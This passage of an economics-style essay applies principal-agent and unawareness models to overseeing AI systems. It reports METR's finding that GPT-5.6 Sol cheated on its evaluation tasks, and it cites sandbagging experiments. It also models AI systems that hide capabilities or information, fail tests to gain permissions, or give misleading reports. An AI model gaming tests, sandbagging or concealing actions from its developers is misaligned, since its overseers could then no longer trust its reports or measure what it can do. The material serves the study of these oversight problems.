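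One evaluation from June 2026 suggests that M can be large. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system completes half the time. In some attempts, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depends on how one scores those attempts:

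- About 11 hours if they count as failures.
- About 71 hours if they are left out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.
- More than 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR considers none of these measurements robust, and believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The numbers measure ability in a test, so they do not directly estimate M for any training reward. Still, the most generous scoring rule gives an estimate more than twenty times the strictest one. Training with the generous rule would reinforce the cheating. METR's standard rule counts detected cheating as failure, so only undetected cheating can still count as success. In a reward based on that rule, M would measure the undetected cheating, and the published estimates cannot show how large it is.

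### Which premises the guarantee can do without

Carroll's result can be extended to cover losses and private gains, as long as the principal knows that both are small. With wages and limited liability, the guarantee fails when possible losses reach about half the expected output of the known work, or when private gains match the surplus from that work. Both limits are low for an agent whose actions nobody can list. The wage version of the guarantee fails for such an agent if it could cause a loss many times larger than the value of its task.

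Free rewards restore the result for private gains with a known limit and for any loss that the measure registers, but the designer must then rely entirely on the measure. Errors in the measure only weaken the result while M is smaller than the expected output of the known work. Beyond that point the result fails, however she sets the reward. Reducing M requires better measurement or fewer ways to interfere with it. A designer who cannot list the system's actions may also find it hard to bound M, because she would have to know how wrong her measure could be in situations she has never considered.

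All of this assumes the system pursues its reward. A worker already values pay when he signs the contract, but rewards in training help form whatever aims the system ends up with. Bergemann and colleagues stress that these aims emerge from an opaque process, in which the system first learns to predict text and later training modifies the result in complicated ways. They cite earlier work on systems that coherently pursue a goal other than the one their designers specified.

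We can represent a partial interest in reward by saying that the system values each unit of reward at β. The bound with an accurate measure is then 100 − (25 + B)/(αβ). If β is at least one-tenth, the designer can multiply α by ten and get at least the bound she would have if β were one. If β may be zero, no reward guarantees her anything, because the system may choose the unlisted action for reasons that the reward does not affect.

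## Principals who do not know that actions are missing

Worst-case design such as Carroll's helps only a principal who suspects that her list of actions is incomplete. If she is sure the list is complete, the worst case she considers for any contract is the payoff she already expects from it, so the contract with the best guarantee is the ordinary optimal contract. In the running example, working costs the agent 25 and yields 200 half the time. A principal who is sure that the agent can only work or idle will pay 50 for a success, however cautious she is. If he sends in old work, she gets 7.5 on average instead of 75.

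Giving the agent half of output would still guarantee the principal 25, whatever she believes. But she has no reason to offer it, since by her own calculation the half share lowers her payoff from 75 to 50. Someone who suspects that actions are missing, such as her employer or a regulator, would have to require it.

### Surprises after signing

*Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (Zhao, 2008) adds unawareness of actions to the standard model. Either party may never have thought of some action that he or the other could take, so either may be surprised after signing the contract. Carlier and Davidson take their example of an unawareness model from this paper. In the example, a worker inflates his short-run performance in a way that later hurts his employer.

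Zhao also allows the principal to be wrong about what the agent is aware of, and finds that awareness is not always valuable. For instance, suppose in the running example that neither party has thought of sending in old work. The principal pays 50, the agent works and she keeps 75. If the idea then occurs to her and she wrongly assumes that he has had it too, she raises the payment to about 55.56 and keeps 72.2, which is 2.8 less than before. If he had already known the trick, thinking of it would have gained her about 65.

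Surprises can come from nature or from people. Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, gives the example of a car dealer who secretly changes features that the contract does not mention, a possibility the buyer has never considered. Someone who can profit from causing a surprise has a reason to keep the other party from thinking of it beforehand.

In the better-known papers, the agent is the unaware party. In *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, von Thadden and Zhao (2012) study a worker who does not realise he can choose his effort. He makes a default effort out of habit, as some employees keep their tools in good condition without any reward for it. If the principal writes effort into the contract, the worker realises that he has a choice, and she then has to pay him enough to choose well. She therefore leaves effort out of the contract if his default is close to what she would ideally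 want, and includes it if his default is far off. When she employs many workers and cannot tell which are aware, the aware ones exploit a contract that ties pay only loosely to results, so leaving effort out benefits her only if unaware workers are common.

Auster (2013) considers an agent who has not thought of certain events that would be evidence about his effort. For example, a factory manager might never have considered that a product could be recalled. If the principal doesn't mention recalls, the manager may accept the job for less because he overlooks that risk. Mentioning them lets her cut his pay when one happens. In Auster's model, the best contract mentions events that are unlikely but highly informative about effort.

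Both papers help explain why employers leave things out of contracts, but their principals know everything the agent could do. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) reviews this literature and names only a few models in which the agent is aware of more than the principal. Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and also found few.

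### An agent who chooses what to show

A principal who draws up her list by watching the agent depends on what he lets her see. A software developer might hide a quick way of working while the client is planning a project, or a sales representative might underperform on purpose so that selling looks harder than it is. These are the examples of Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, who model the problem in three stages:

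1. The agent knows his real action set and chooses a set of actions to show the principal.
2. The principal believes that this set is complete and offers the contract that would be best for her if it were.
3. The agent takes the action that she expects him to choose from the set he has shown.

The last stage keeps the principal from discovering the deception, because an honest agent with only the displayed actions would behave the same way, so nothing she observes contradicts her list. The three stages represent the end of a long relationship in which her beliefs have settled. Deng and Li assume that she has seen enough results to check how often each action succeeds, so the agent can display only actions whose results he can produce. His possible gain depends on whether she can also check what each action costs him.

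If she can't, he can take the whole surplus. In the running example, he shows two actions, idling and working, and behaves as if working cost him 100 instead of 25, so he idles whenever the payment for a success is less than 200. The principal concludes that she would have to pay 100 on average for output worth 100, which leaves her indifferent between hiring him and not. If she hires him, he gains the whole surplus of 75, because working really costs him 25. He can give her a reason to hire him by behaving as if working cost 99. She then pays 198 for a success and keeps 1 on average, while he gains 74.

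Worst-case design would not help her here, even if she suspected that the agent had unlisted actions. It would protect her against those actions, but Carroll's principal still takes the cost of the known work as given. If she wrongly believed that working cost 99, she would offer him about 99.5 per cent of output and keep half a unit.

If the principal can check costs, the agent can still make work look expensive by wasting effort, but he has to bear every cost that he shows her. If he showed only idling and one wasteful way of working, he would gain nothing, because she would pay him exactly what the work cost. He also needs to show her some intermediate actions, so that she has to pay him extra to choose full effort over them.

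The agent can produce any average output between 0 and 100 by working on some tasks and idling on others. His best strategy, calculated from Deng and Li's formulas, is to show the principal the following responses to different payments.

| Payment for a success | Share of tasks on which he works | Principal's average payoff per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 27.6 |
| 100 | 55% | 27.6 |
| 145 | 100% | 27.6 |

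A payment of 50 is enough to make every task worth his effort, but he works on only 37 per cent of them at that rate. As the payment rises, he works more but also wastes more effort, so each increase in output looks more expensive than the last. The principal earns the same at every payment in the table. Deng and Li assume that she then picks the payment with the highest output, and the agent could make that payment slightly better for her while giving up almost nothing.

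She therefore pays about 145 for a success, or 72.4 on average. The agent bears a cost of 44.8, of which 19.8 is waste, and gains 27.6. Together they get 55.2 instead of the 75 that the work could have yielded. The rent arises for the same reason as in the worked example from Dütting and colleagues, where the principal had to pay extra because moderate effort was on the list, except that here the agent put the moderate actions on the list himself.

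In this example the agent gets exactly 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the largest surplus that his real actions could create. Deng and Li prove that he can always secure at least this fraction when the principal can check costs, whatever his real actions are and however many levels of output are possible. They also show that, for tasks that either succeed or fail, he can find his best display by maximising a concave function of two variables. Standard methods can do this, so an agent would not need extraordinary intelligence to find it.

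The principal has no such floor. Deng and Li construct cases in which she receives a fraction 1/(1 + ln M) of the largest possible surplus, where M measures how widely the agent's actions differ in expected output. When M is 1,000 she gets about 13 per cent, and when it is a million about 7 per cent, so her share can be as small as one likes, although it falls slowly. If no basic action other than idling produces less than 1/L of the expected output of the most productive one, she is sure of at least

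(1/e − 1/e²) / (1 + ln L)

of the largest surplus. This bound applies when a task either succeeds or fails, or when she pays a fixed share of output. It is about 23 per cent when L is 1 and about 3 per cent when L is 1,000.

A growing action set therefore hurts this principal differently from Carroll's. Adding a thousand actions of similar productivity leaves the percentage unchanged, but adding one that produces almost nothing can reduce it to nearly zero. The standard model is stretched if she can check costs and L is limited, because she keeps a positive but smaller payoff, and it is broken if she cannot check costs, because she can then count on no more than she would get without an agent.

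### What an agent would choose to reveal

The agents in Deng and Li's model control everything the principal believes about them. Francetich and Schipper ask a narrower question about when an agent who knows that the principal has overlooked something would choose to tell her. Their principal buys some quantity of a good from an agent without knowing his cost per unit, and she has not thought of some of the costs he might have. Their examples are a government that orders a new weapon system and an economics professor who hires someone to remodel her house. The principal overlooks possible costs rather than actions, but like a principal who overlooks actions, she designs the contract from an incomplete list.

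Before the principal offers any terms, the agent can tell her that other costs are possible, without saying that one of them is his own. She works out what this implies about him by asking which agents would gain from telling her. The costs she already knew about, except any she rules out this way, keep their relative probabilities. For example, if she thought two of them equally likely before she heard of a third, she still does.

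A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main results. The professor values the work at 60. She thinks it costs a builder either 9 or 19, with equal chance, and she offers a single price in multiples of 10. Her best offer is 20, which both kinds of builder accept. A builder whose cost is 29 would refuse, so he tells her that such costs exist. If she now considers the three costs equally likely, her best offer is 30, because an offer of 20 would fail one time in three. The builder with a cost of 29 gets the job and the other two earn 10 more than before, so all three have a reason to tell her.

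Now suppose the professor values the work at 45 and knows of costs of 19 and 29 but not of 9. She offers 30. If she learned that a builder might do the work for 9, she would lower her offer to 20, since two builders in three would accept it. A builder with a cost of 9 or 19 would then earn 10 less, and one with a cost of 29 would lose the job, so none of them tells her.

Francetich and Schipper prove that this pattern holds generally at the two extremes. If the principal has overlooked only higher costs, every agent with one of those costs tells her, because otherwise he gets no business; if she has overlooked only lower costs, no agent tells her. When there are three possible costs and she has overlooked the highest, the other two types of agent also want her to know about it, because they look better by comparison. With more than three, a lower-cost agent may prefer that she not find out,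 because she may then concentrate on higher-cost agents and stop offering terms that suit him, so that he has to accept terms meant for someone else.

An agent's silence about an action does not make a principal suspicious if the principal has never thought of that action. A professor who has never thought of cheaper ways to remodel a house, for example, draws no conclusion when a builder doesn't mention them. In standard models of disclosure, a seller with good evidence about his product shows it, so buyers take silence as a bad sign and sellers with weaker evidence have to show theirs too. Francetich and Schipper cite earlier work by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, who found that this reasoning fails when the buyer may be unaware of what the evidence is about.

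In the running example, the same reasoning separates the shortcuts the agent would reveal from those he would hide. At a payment of 50, sending in old work earns him 2.5. If he told the principal about it, and she could use the information only to change his pay, she would raise the payment to about 55.56 to keep him working. He would then earn about 2.8, slightly more than before, and she would gain about 65.

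A better shortcut gives him the opposite incentive. Suppose he has a free method that succeeds four times in ten. At a payment of 50, it earns him 20 and leaves her 60. If she knew about it, she would pay him next to nothing and keep about 80, so he keeps it to himself. The agent hides free shortcuts that succeed more than one time in four and reveals the less productive ones, which would cost her the most.

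This reassuring result depends on the principal being able to do little with what she learns. If old files carry dates, a principal who has heard of the trick can check the dates, refuse to pay for old work and go back to paying 50. The agent would lose his 2.5 by telling her about the trick, so he says nothing, and she keeps receiving 7.5.

### A promise that makes disclosure safe

A principal can remove this reason for silence by promising to keep her current choice unless the agent agrees to replace it. Piermont proposes this promise for the investor in his example, and under it the broker cannot end up worse off by disclosing anything. The payoffs in that example are as follows, with the two exchange rates equally likely.

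| Asset | Investor, favourable rate | Investor, unfavourable rate | Broker, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Gamma | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The investor starts with beta. Without the promise, she would respond to news about exchange rates by buying alpha at the favourable rate and beta at the unfavourable one, which gives her 5 and the broker 1. With the promise, she has to settle for gamma at the favourable rate and beta at the unfavourable one, which gives her 4 and the broker 3.

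The broker may still choose to reveal his information gradually. In a second version of the example, the investor has not thought of beta either, so she starts with alpha, which gives her 2 and the broker nothing. If he told her everything at once, she could choose the plan worth 5 to her and 1 to him, and he would accept it because 1 is more than nothing. Instead, he first tells her only about beta. She switches to it, and the promise now protects his payoff of 2. He then tells her about exchange rates, and they end with 4 for her and 3 for him. She learns everything in the end, but gets 1 less than if he had told her everything at once.

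Piermont calls this procedure an iterated revelation mechanism, because the expert can keep revealing things and the decision maker can keep making proposals until the expert has nothing to add or rejects a proposal. He proves that any scheme that gets the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to a procedure of this kind. He also proves that a decision maker who wants the best worst-case outcome should always make the proposal that would be best if there were nothing more to learn, so she does not need to reason about what she might be missing.

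This is why the promise suits a principal who doesn't suspect a gap unusually well. She thinks giving the agent half of output would waste 25, but she expects a promise that disclosure will do no harm to cost her nothing, because she believes there is nothing to disclose. A firm could adopt the promise as a standing rule. In the running example, the agent would mention the old work, and the principal could start checking dates as long as he still earned at least 2.5. Paying him 55 for new work that succeeds would meet that condition, and she would keep 72.5.

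The promise works only if the agent believes it, so the principal must be unable to go back on it once she has heard what he knows. Piermont doubts that a politician who drafts a law could credibly give a scientific adviser a veto over each new draft. If the principal cannot make such a commitment, Piermont's theorem implies that no scheme guarantees full disclosure. Piermont also assumes that the agent understands everything that the principal understands. If each knows of possibilities that the other has missed, there may be no efficient scheme under which both are willing to reveal them.

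His model also excludes news that changes the value of what the decision maker already understood. The machine that repairs the oceans has such news. Suppose its reward for normal acidity is 60. The catalyst then earns it 50 after costs and spreading lime earns it 5, so it has no reason to tell its designers about the loss of oxygen if they will respond by ruling out the catalyst. To leave it no worse off, they could promise a reward of 150 for restoring the oceans without loss of oxygen, which would make lime worth 50 to the machine. If rewards are only numbers in a training program, the designers lose nothing by raising them.

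The promise would also require the designers to keep the old reward if the machine rejected the new one, even though they now knew that the old reward could lead to everyone suffocating. No sensible designer would keep that promise, and a machine that understood this would have no reason to rely on it. Piermont's scheme therefore becomes less credible as the need for disclosure becomes more urgent.

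### Do the results go beyond the assumptions?

Carlier and Davidson doubted that models of unawareness could teach much, because the models' conclusions seemed to follow directly from their assumptions. This criticism applies to Zhao's worker and nearly applies to the agent who pretends that working costs 100. It is much weaker when costs can be checked or the agent can decide what to disclose. Few people would guess that an agent gains by showing the principal more of his actions, or that he would choose to reveal his worst shortcuts and hide his best ones. Francetich and Schipper's result for three costs has an appealing explanation, but the result can fail when there are more than three.

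The exact fractions deserve less trust than the direction of the effects. Deng and Li point out that a special case of their model is mathematically equivalent to a 2023 model by Daniel Garrett and others, in which the agent openly commits to a technology of his choice and each party gets 1/e of the highest expected output. The fraction therefore doesn't depend on the principal's unawareness, which only spares the agent from having to commit. But when a task either succeeds or fails and the principal can check costs, hiding actions never leaves the agent worse off, or the principal better off, than if she had known every action. Their combined payoff may rise or fall.

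None of these models can show whether a catastrophic action exists. Deng and Li set the lowest output at zero, and their agent always does what the principal expects, so at worst the principal earns nothing. In Francetich and Schipper's model, the agent delivers whatever quantity he has agreed to, and only his cost is uncertain. A modeler could add a disastrous action to either model, but would have to decide how bad it was and whether the agent had it. The models therefore do not affect Carlier and Davidson's other objections, that people disagree mainly about whether designers will overlook such an action and that nobody knows what a superintelligent system could do.

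The evidence on that question has to come from studying the agent. Deng and Li's model does bear on AI accidents here, because it shows when past behaviour is a poor guide. They note that most methods for learning a good contract from experience assume either a new agent in each round or one who responds only to the current pay offer. Such an agent has no reason to hide anything, so the principal's list improves as she watches him. An agent who cares about later contracts, however, can shape the record she uses to draw up the list. Developers would need some reason to think that an AI system has no aims beyond the test before treating a long series of harmless tests as evidence of what it cannot do.

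## What it means for an agent to be more capable than its principal

An agent can be more capable than its principal because it has more actions available, better information or better reasoning. A tax adviser, for example, may have a licence to file forms that his client cannot file, or he may have read rulings that she hasn't. Or they may both have read the same rulings, but he sees a way to combine them that she would never have thought of.

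Carlier and Davidson do not separate these advantages when they complain that economists rarely study a principal who is weaker than the agent. Economists do rarely study agents who reason better than the principal. But standard models have always allowed the agent better information, and some recent ones also let him take actions that the principal cannot take herself or does not know he can take.

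### Better information

Holmstrom's agent learns something about his task after signing the contract, so he knows more than the principal when he acts, which can benefit her. In the running example, working costs the agent 25 and yields 200 half the time, so she pays 50 for a success and keeps 75 on average. Suppose that work always succeeds on half of all tasks and always fails on the rest. An agent who can tell them apart works only on the tasks that will succeed, and a payment of 25 is enough to cover his cost. The principal then keeps 87.5 on average, because she no longer has to compensate the agent for work on tasks that fail.

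Other knowledge the agent has costs the principal money. Suppose instead that working costs the agent nothing on half the tasks and 50 on the other half. If he cannot tell which is which, his average cost is 25, and she pays 50 and keeps 75 as before. If he can tell, she can either pay 100, so that he works on every task, or pay almost nothing, so that he works only on the easy ones. She keeps 50 either way.

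In both cases the principal knows less than the agent but reasons just as well, because she can work out how he will use whatever he learns.

### Better reasoning

Economists already study "infinitely smart" agents, as Hanson points out, but the principals in those models are infinitely smart too, so the models don't address a gap in reasoning between agent and principal. In an online discussion, he claimed that economists also have models in which a perfectly rational agent works for a principal whose reasoning is limited, and that these do not show hugely greater rents. He added that anyone who thinks relative intelligence creates large agency problems should offer a concrete model showing this.

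Wei Dai asked Hanson to name the models. Dai found their conclusions counterintuitive and wanted to check whether they depended on assumptions that would not hold between people and advanced AI. Hanson replied with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". Dai answered that the question was about specific models, and that the five review papers cited in Hanson's post had turned up none. Hanson then added "bounded rationality" to the search terms and linked to three papers. Dai reported that in all three, either the agent was the limited party or both were equally limited. Another participant had also searched and found nothing, but conceded that the search might have been poor.

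Hanson's claim has little support because nobody can check the assumptions of models he did not name. The models may still exist, even though Dai failed to find them.

One of the two papers that Carlier and Davidson found is Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, in which either party can be the limited one. Even this is a doubtful example of a gap in reasoning, because when the principal is the limited party, her list of actions is too short but she reasons correctly from it. Carlier also mentioned papers in which the two parties start with different beliefs, and noted that the agent typically holds the false ones.

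*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, October 2026) follows the same pattern, although it is partly about delegating to AI systems. It studies a task with several steps, in which the principal knows how each action changes the situation while the agent is mistaken about it. She doesn't know which mistaken view he holds, but she has a finite list of candidates. In each round she picks a candidate according to her current beliefs, calculates the best contract for an agent who holds that view, watches what he does and revises her beliefs. To find the contract, she works backwards from the last step and predicts the agent's best response at every point.

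Yılmaz and colleagues first ran simulations in which the principal knew exactly what the agent believed. On average over 20 randomly generated problems, she promised a mistaken agent more than she would a well-informed one, but she paid out less and ended up better off. The agent overestimated what he would receive.

Such a result does not extend to a mistaken principal. Suppose the agent in the running example wrongly believes that working succeeds six times in ten instead of five. He will work for a payment of about 41.67, so on average he loses about 4 and the principal keeps about 79, which is 4 more than if he knew the truth. If the principal makes this mistake and the agent knows the truth, she offers him the same 41.67, he idles, and she gets nothing instead of the 75 she would have earned on average without the mistake.

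### Options an agent can hide but not invent

Recent models of agents with more actions rely on the fact that an agent can conceal an ability but cannot fake one. Bergemann and colleagues therefore treat a capability as a certificate that the agent can choose whether to present. For example, a system that can write working malware can deliberately fail a malware test, but a system that cannot write it cannot pass. Information has the same property, because a well-informed agent can ignore what it knows.

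Tests of ability cannot distinguish between agents that differ only in their aims. In this framework, one agent can imitate another if it has at least the same actions and at least as good information. Two agents with identical capabilities and opposite aims can therefore imitate each other.

Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on them or to training that removed the ability. They also argue that a system can behave this way without understanding its situation, because retraining the systems that developers catch misbehaving leaves behind the misbehaviour they fail to catch.

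The assumption that nobody can fake an ability holds only for some tests. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was far higher when cheating counted as success. A designer who scored it that way would have credited the model with abilities it had not shown. Successful cheating is arguably an ability too, but not the one the test was supposed to certify.

### An agent whose secret is his list of options

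Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study a principal who can understand any option she sees but relies on the agent to tell her which ones are feasible. The agent can show her all of his options or only some. The principal commits in advance to how she will respond to each possible proposal. To keep the problem manageable, Gan and Li assume that the possible sets of options are nested, so for any two sets, one contains the other.

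One of their motivating cases is a civil servant who proposes reforms. Suppose a minister can choose among the following options once the civil servant has proposed them. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Civil servant's payoff | Minister's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Enlarge the department | 4 | 4 |
| Streamline the department | 1 | 10 |

Every civil servant knows how to enlarge the department, and some also know how to streamline it. If the minister picks the best proposal she receives, a civil servant who knows both will mention only the enlargement, which gives him a payoff of 4 instead of 1.

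She can prevent this by committing to approve an enlargement only one time in four when it is the only proposal. Hiding the better reform then earns him 1 on average, no more than he gets from revealing it. This commitment gives her 10 from a civil servant who can streamline but only 1 on average from one who can't. If she always approved the enlargement, she would get 4 from either. She should make this commitment if more than one civil servant in three knows how to streamline, and otherwise approve every enlargement.

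If streamlining were worth 6 to the civil servant, he would propose it willingly, and the principal would do as well as if she knew all his options. More generally, Gan and Li prove that the agent's payoff must never fall as he reveals more options. If the principal's favourite choices already satisfy this condition, she can act as if nothing were hidden. If they don't, she gives agents with different numbers of options the same payoff over some range, and passes up some of the gains their proposals make possible.

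Gan and Li also prove that the principal gains when agents tend to have more options. In the example, her expected payoff rises from 4 when few civil servants can streamline to 10 when all can. This supports Hanson's suspicion that a rich twelve-year-old would not do worse if the people to choose from were more capable.

Gan and Li's agent cannot use an option he hides. A civil servant who hides a reform from the minister leaves it undone, whereas the agent in the running example can send in old work without telling anyone. Gan and Li's minister is also better off than the principal in Deng and Li's model of strategic disclosure, because she knows that the civil servant may be hiding something and how likely that is. She benefits from an agent with more options because she knows these odds, understands every proposal and can veto it.

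### When aims, actions and information are all unknown

Bergemann and colleagues drop the veto and let the agent act. Their designer knows neither what the AI system wants, nor which actions it can take, nor how much it knows about the situation. The model proceeds as follows:

1. The system makes a report about itself. This can be literal, or it can be its behaviour in tests before deployment.
2. The designer recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action. She can also prohibit actions.
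3. The system receives its private information about the situation.
4. The system chooses any action it is able to take and has reason to choose, whether or not it is the recommended one.

The designer has to deter false reports, disobedience, and combinations of the two. For example, a system might deliberately fail a test, receive the permissions meant for a weak system, and then use them to do something no weak system could. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can consider only schemes in which every system reports honestly and then obeys, because such schemes can achieve any outcome that other schemes can.

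Even when a designer can give rewards at no loss to herself, she may be unable to get the behavior she wants, because the rewards may depend only on the system's action and not on the situation in which it acts. Suppose a system screens payments, and the designer wants it to block fraudulent ones and approve honest ones. She sees what it does but cannot tell which payments are fraudulent. The system gains 1 from each wrong decision and nothing from each right one. If she raises the reward for blocking enough that the system blocks fraudulent payments, it will block honest ones too. No pair of rewards for blocking and approving will make it sort the payments correctly, because each reward is the same whether the payment is fraudulent or honest.

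Bergemann and colleagues give the exact condition for this part of the problem. The designer's plan assigns an action to each situation the system may observe. Rewards based on actions alone can support the plan exactly when no rearrangement of those actions among the situations would raise the system's total payoff before rewards. In the example, swapping the two actions raises that total from 0 to 2, so no such reward works. A second condition of the same form applies to reports. It covers only the false reports that a system is able to make, which helps the designer because weak systems cannot claim to be strong.

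#### Does capability go with good aims?

Their application to sandbagging shows what the designer can learn from testing. In a version with invented numbers, an AI system sets repair budgets. The right amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. The system always knows the right amount but wants to exceed it by a fixed number, its bias. The designer's loss is the square of the error. She cannot check the right amount and can only set a spending limit.

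If she knows the bias is b, the best limit is 100 − b. A limit of a takes effect whenever the right amount is above a − b, and the system then spends exactly a. The best a is therefore the average right amount in those cases, which is halfway between a − b and 100. Solving for a gives 100 − b.

Now suppose the designer has one of two equally likely systems. The weak one can manage budgets of up to 80, and the strong one can manage any budget. The strong system can pass for the weak one, but not the reverse. The designer knows how bias varies with strength, but not which system she has.

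| | Bias | Best limit if the designer knew the system | Best limit she can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong system is less biased** | | | |
| Weak system | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Strong system | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| **Strong system is more biased** | | | |
| Weak system | 10 | 80 | 71 |
| Strong system | 40 | 60 | 71 |

When the strong system is less biased, the principal wants to give it the higher limit. The strong system gains nothing by failing the test, and the weak system cannot pass, so she does exactly as well as if she knew which system she had, although she would do better with an unbiased one.

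When the strong system is more biased, the designer would like to give it a limit of 60 and the weak one a limit of 80. But the strong system would then fail the test on purpose to get 80. The best she can do is set a single limit of about 71 for both, so the test doesn't help her. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias first rises and then falls with capability, the designer may have to treat systems of middling capability alike, but she can still give the most capable ones more freedom because they can prove how capable they are.

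These results make the value of capability tests depend on how bias changes with capability in AI systems, which the model cannot establish. In the model, the designer knows this relationship, but people who disagree about AI risk disagree about it. If she were unsure whether the strong system was more or less biased than the weak one, she would learn from a passed test that the system was strong, but not whether to trust it.

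Like Holmstrom's model, this one excludes actions the designer has never considered. Each system may have a different set of actions, but every set comes from one finite universe that she knows. (The application uses a continuous range of budgets, which she also knows in full.) She therefore knows the odds but not the gap.

A universe of actions can also be finite and known but too large to work with. Bergemann and colleagues allow an action to be a whole sequence of steps. With ten possible commands at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. They show that a standard method can quickly check whether a given plan is feasible for the designer, meaning that some rewards would support it. However, the check is quick only relative to the size of the problem, and they offer no general fast method for finding the best plan.

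### Advice from a system that knows everything

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives the AI an even larger advantage in information, but the designer doesn't need to predict what it will do. She has to decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. She knows from past data how many patients need the treatment, and she can give the AI another attribute of each patient, which may or may not be related to need. The AI knows the true relationship. It is either aligned and reports the truth, or misaligned and tries to do as much harm as it can.

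Even a misaligned AI's report has to agree with the principal's data, or she would detect the lie. This does not protect her much. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. Suppose there are 1,000 patients. In the best case, the 400 in the smaller group are exactly those who need treatment, the AI reports this, and she gains 400. In the worst case, the same 400 need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 600 is 400, so the report fits her data. She treats the 600 patients who don't need it and loses 600.

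She can limit the harm by choosing an attribute that few patients have. Suppose that only 250 patients in 1,000 need treatment and that 10 of the 1,000 have the attribute. A misaligned AI can get those 10 treated by mistake. It cannot get the other 990 treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, and she knows from her data that only 250 patients do. The most she can lose is therefore 10, which is also the most she can gain. If 250 patients had the attribute, both limits would rise to 250.

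This one-for-one exchange holds when fewer than a third of patients need treatment or more than two-thirds do. When needs are more evenly balanced, a misaligned AI has more ways to lie. If half the patients need treatment, it can direct the treatment to either side of a 1–99 per cent split. A designer who is optimistic about the AI reveals enough for it to identify exactly who needs treatment. As she gives more weight to the worst case, she stops relying on it for one group after another, starting with those where needs are most lopsided, and eventually gives it no additional information.

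Fudenberg and Liang assume that the AI knows everything relevant, so a more intelligent version could do no more damage. The designer considers every report that would fit her data and works out what each could make her do, so she doesn't have to guess which lie the AI will choose. This protection requires that the AI can only report, that her data are correct and that the harm from every mistake is known. If the AI could also administer the treatment, restricting what it knew about patients would not limit how many it treated.

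### When the principal cannot compute the agent's best response

Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for a task. The principal has a complete list of them, but she needs a day to work out what any one plan costs and produces, and she has time for only ten. The agent can evaluate all 1,000. Listing the other 990 plans doesn't help her write a contract, since she knows nothing about their payoffs. Her limited ability to evaluate plans therefore has the same effect as a list she knows is incomplete, and she can treat it as Carroll does, with the ten plans she has evaluated as her known actions.

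The half share guarantees the principal 25 as long as the agent does not settle for a plan that earns him less than the work she understands. Carroll's guarantee therefore depends on the agent's competence, and the principal does not need to find his best plan herself. If he might misjudge plans and accept one that earns him up to e less than the work she understands, her guarantee falls to 25 − e, where e is smaller for an agent who reasons better.

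The payment of 50 for a success does require her to find his best plan, because it works only if none of the 990 plans she has not evaluated is better for him than ordinary work. The linear programs that Dütting and colleagues describe and the contracts in Yılmaz and colleagues' model have the same weakness. If a brilliant steward could not run up debts, steal or falsify the accounts, Hanson's twelve-year-old could safely offer him a share of the estate's income, but not a contract tailored to her estimate of what he would do.

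Gan and Li's minister has an easier prediction to make, because she only needs to know that the civil servant will reveal a reform if he loses nothing by doing so. But she also has to understand what he reveals. If an AI system proposed a plan too complicated for her to evaluate, she could not tell which payoff went with it, and the system could profit from her poor reasoning even if it had hidden no options from her.

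Better reasoning also creates a problem for bounds that do not require the designer to predict which action the system will choose. When rewards cost nothing, her bound on expected output depends partly on M, the most by which any unlisted action can inflate the measure. If she estimates M by searching for ways to cheat, a system that searches better may find an action that inflates the measure by more than her estimate. Fudenberg and Liang's designer avoids this problem because her limit comes from the number of patients with an attribute, which she can count however clever the AI is.

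Carlier and Davidson suggest in a footnote that military security may be a closer analogue to many AI risks than the usual principal-agent model. Guards have assassinated the national leaders they were assigned to protect, and Carlier and Davidson ask what made such failures likely and how people protected themselves. A leader who cannot work out what a guard is planning can still decide how many guards carry weapons in the room.

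## Permitted actions and incomplete contracts as substitutes for a full list

A principal can decide what the agent may do instead of predicting what he will do, as a leader does by limiting how many guards carry weapons. Or she can leave gaps in the contract and settle later what it doesn't cover. Neither method requires a complete list of actions, but each needs its own assumptions.

### Naming a permitted set

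Holmström set out the first model of delegation by permission in his 1978 thesis and in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). The principal needs a decision, such as the size of a budget, and the best one depends on circumstances that only the agent observes. She names a set of permitted decisions and lets him choose the one he prefers, without tying his pay to the results.

Let d be the decision, θ the circumstances, and Y_P(d, θ) and Y_A(d, θ) the payoffs of the principal and the agent. The agent picks the d from a permitted set D that maximises Y_A(d, θ). The principal knows both payoff functions and the probability of each θ, so she can predict his choice from any set for each θ and permit the set that gives her the highest average Y_P. She would gain nothing by asking him to report θ and committing to a decision for each report, because he would make whichever report led to the decision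 he wanted. The decisions her rule could produce would therefore act as a permitted set.

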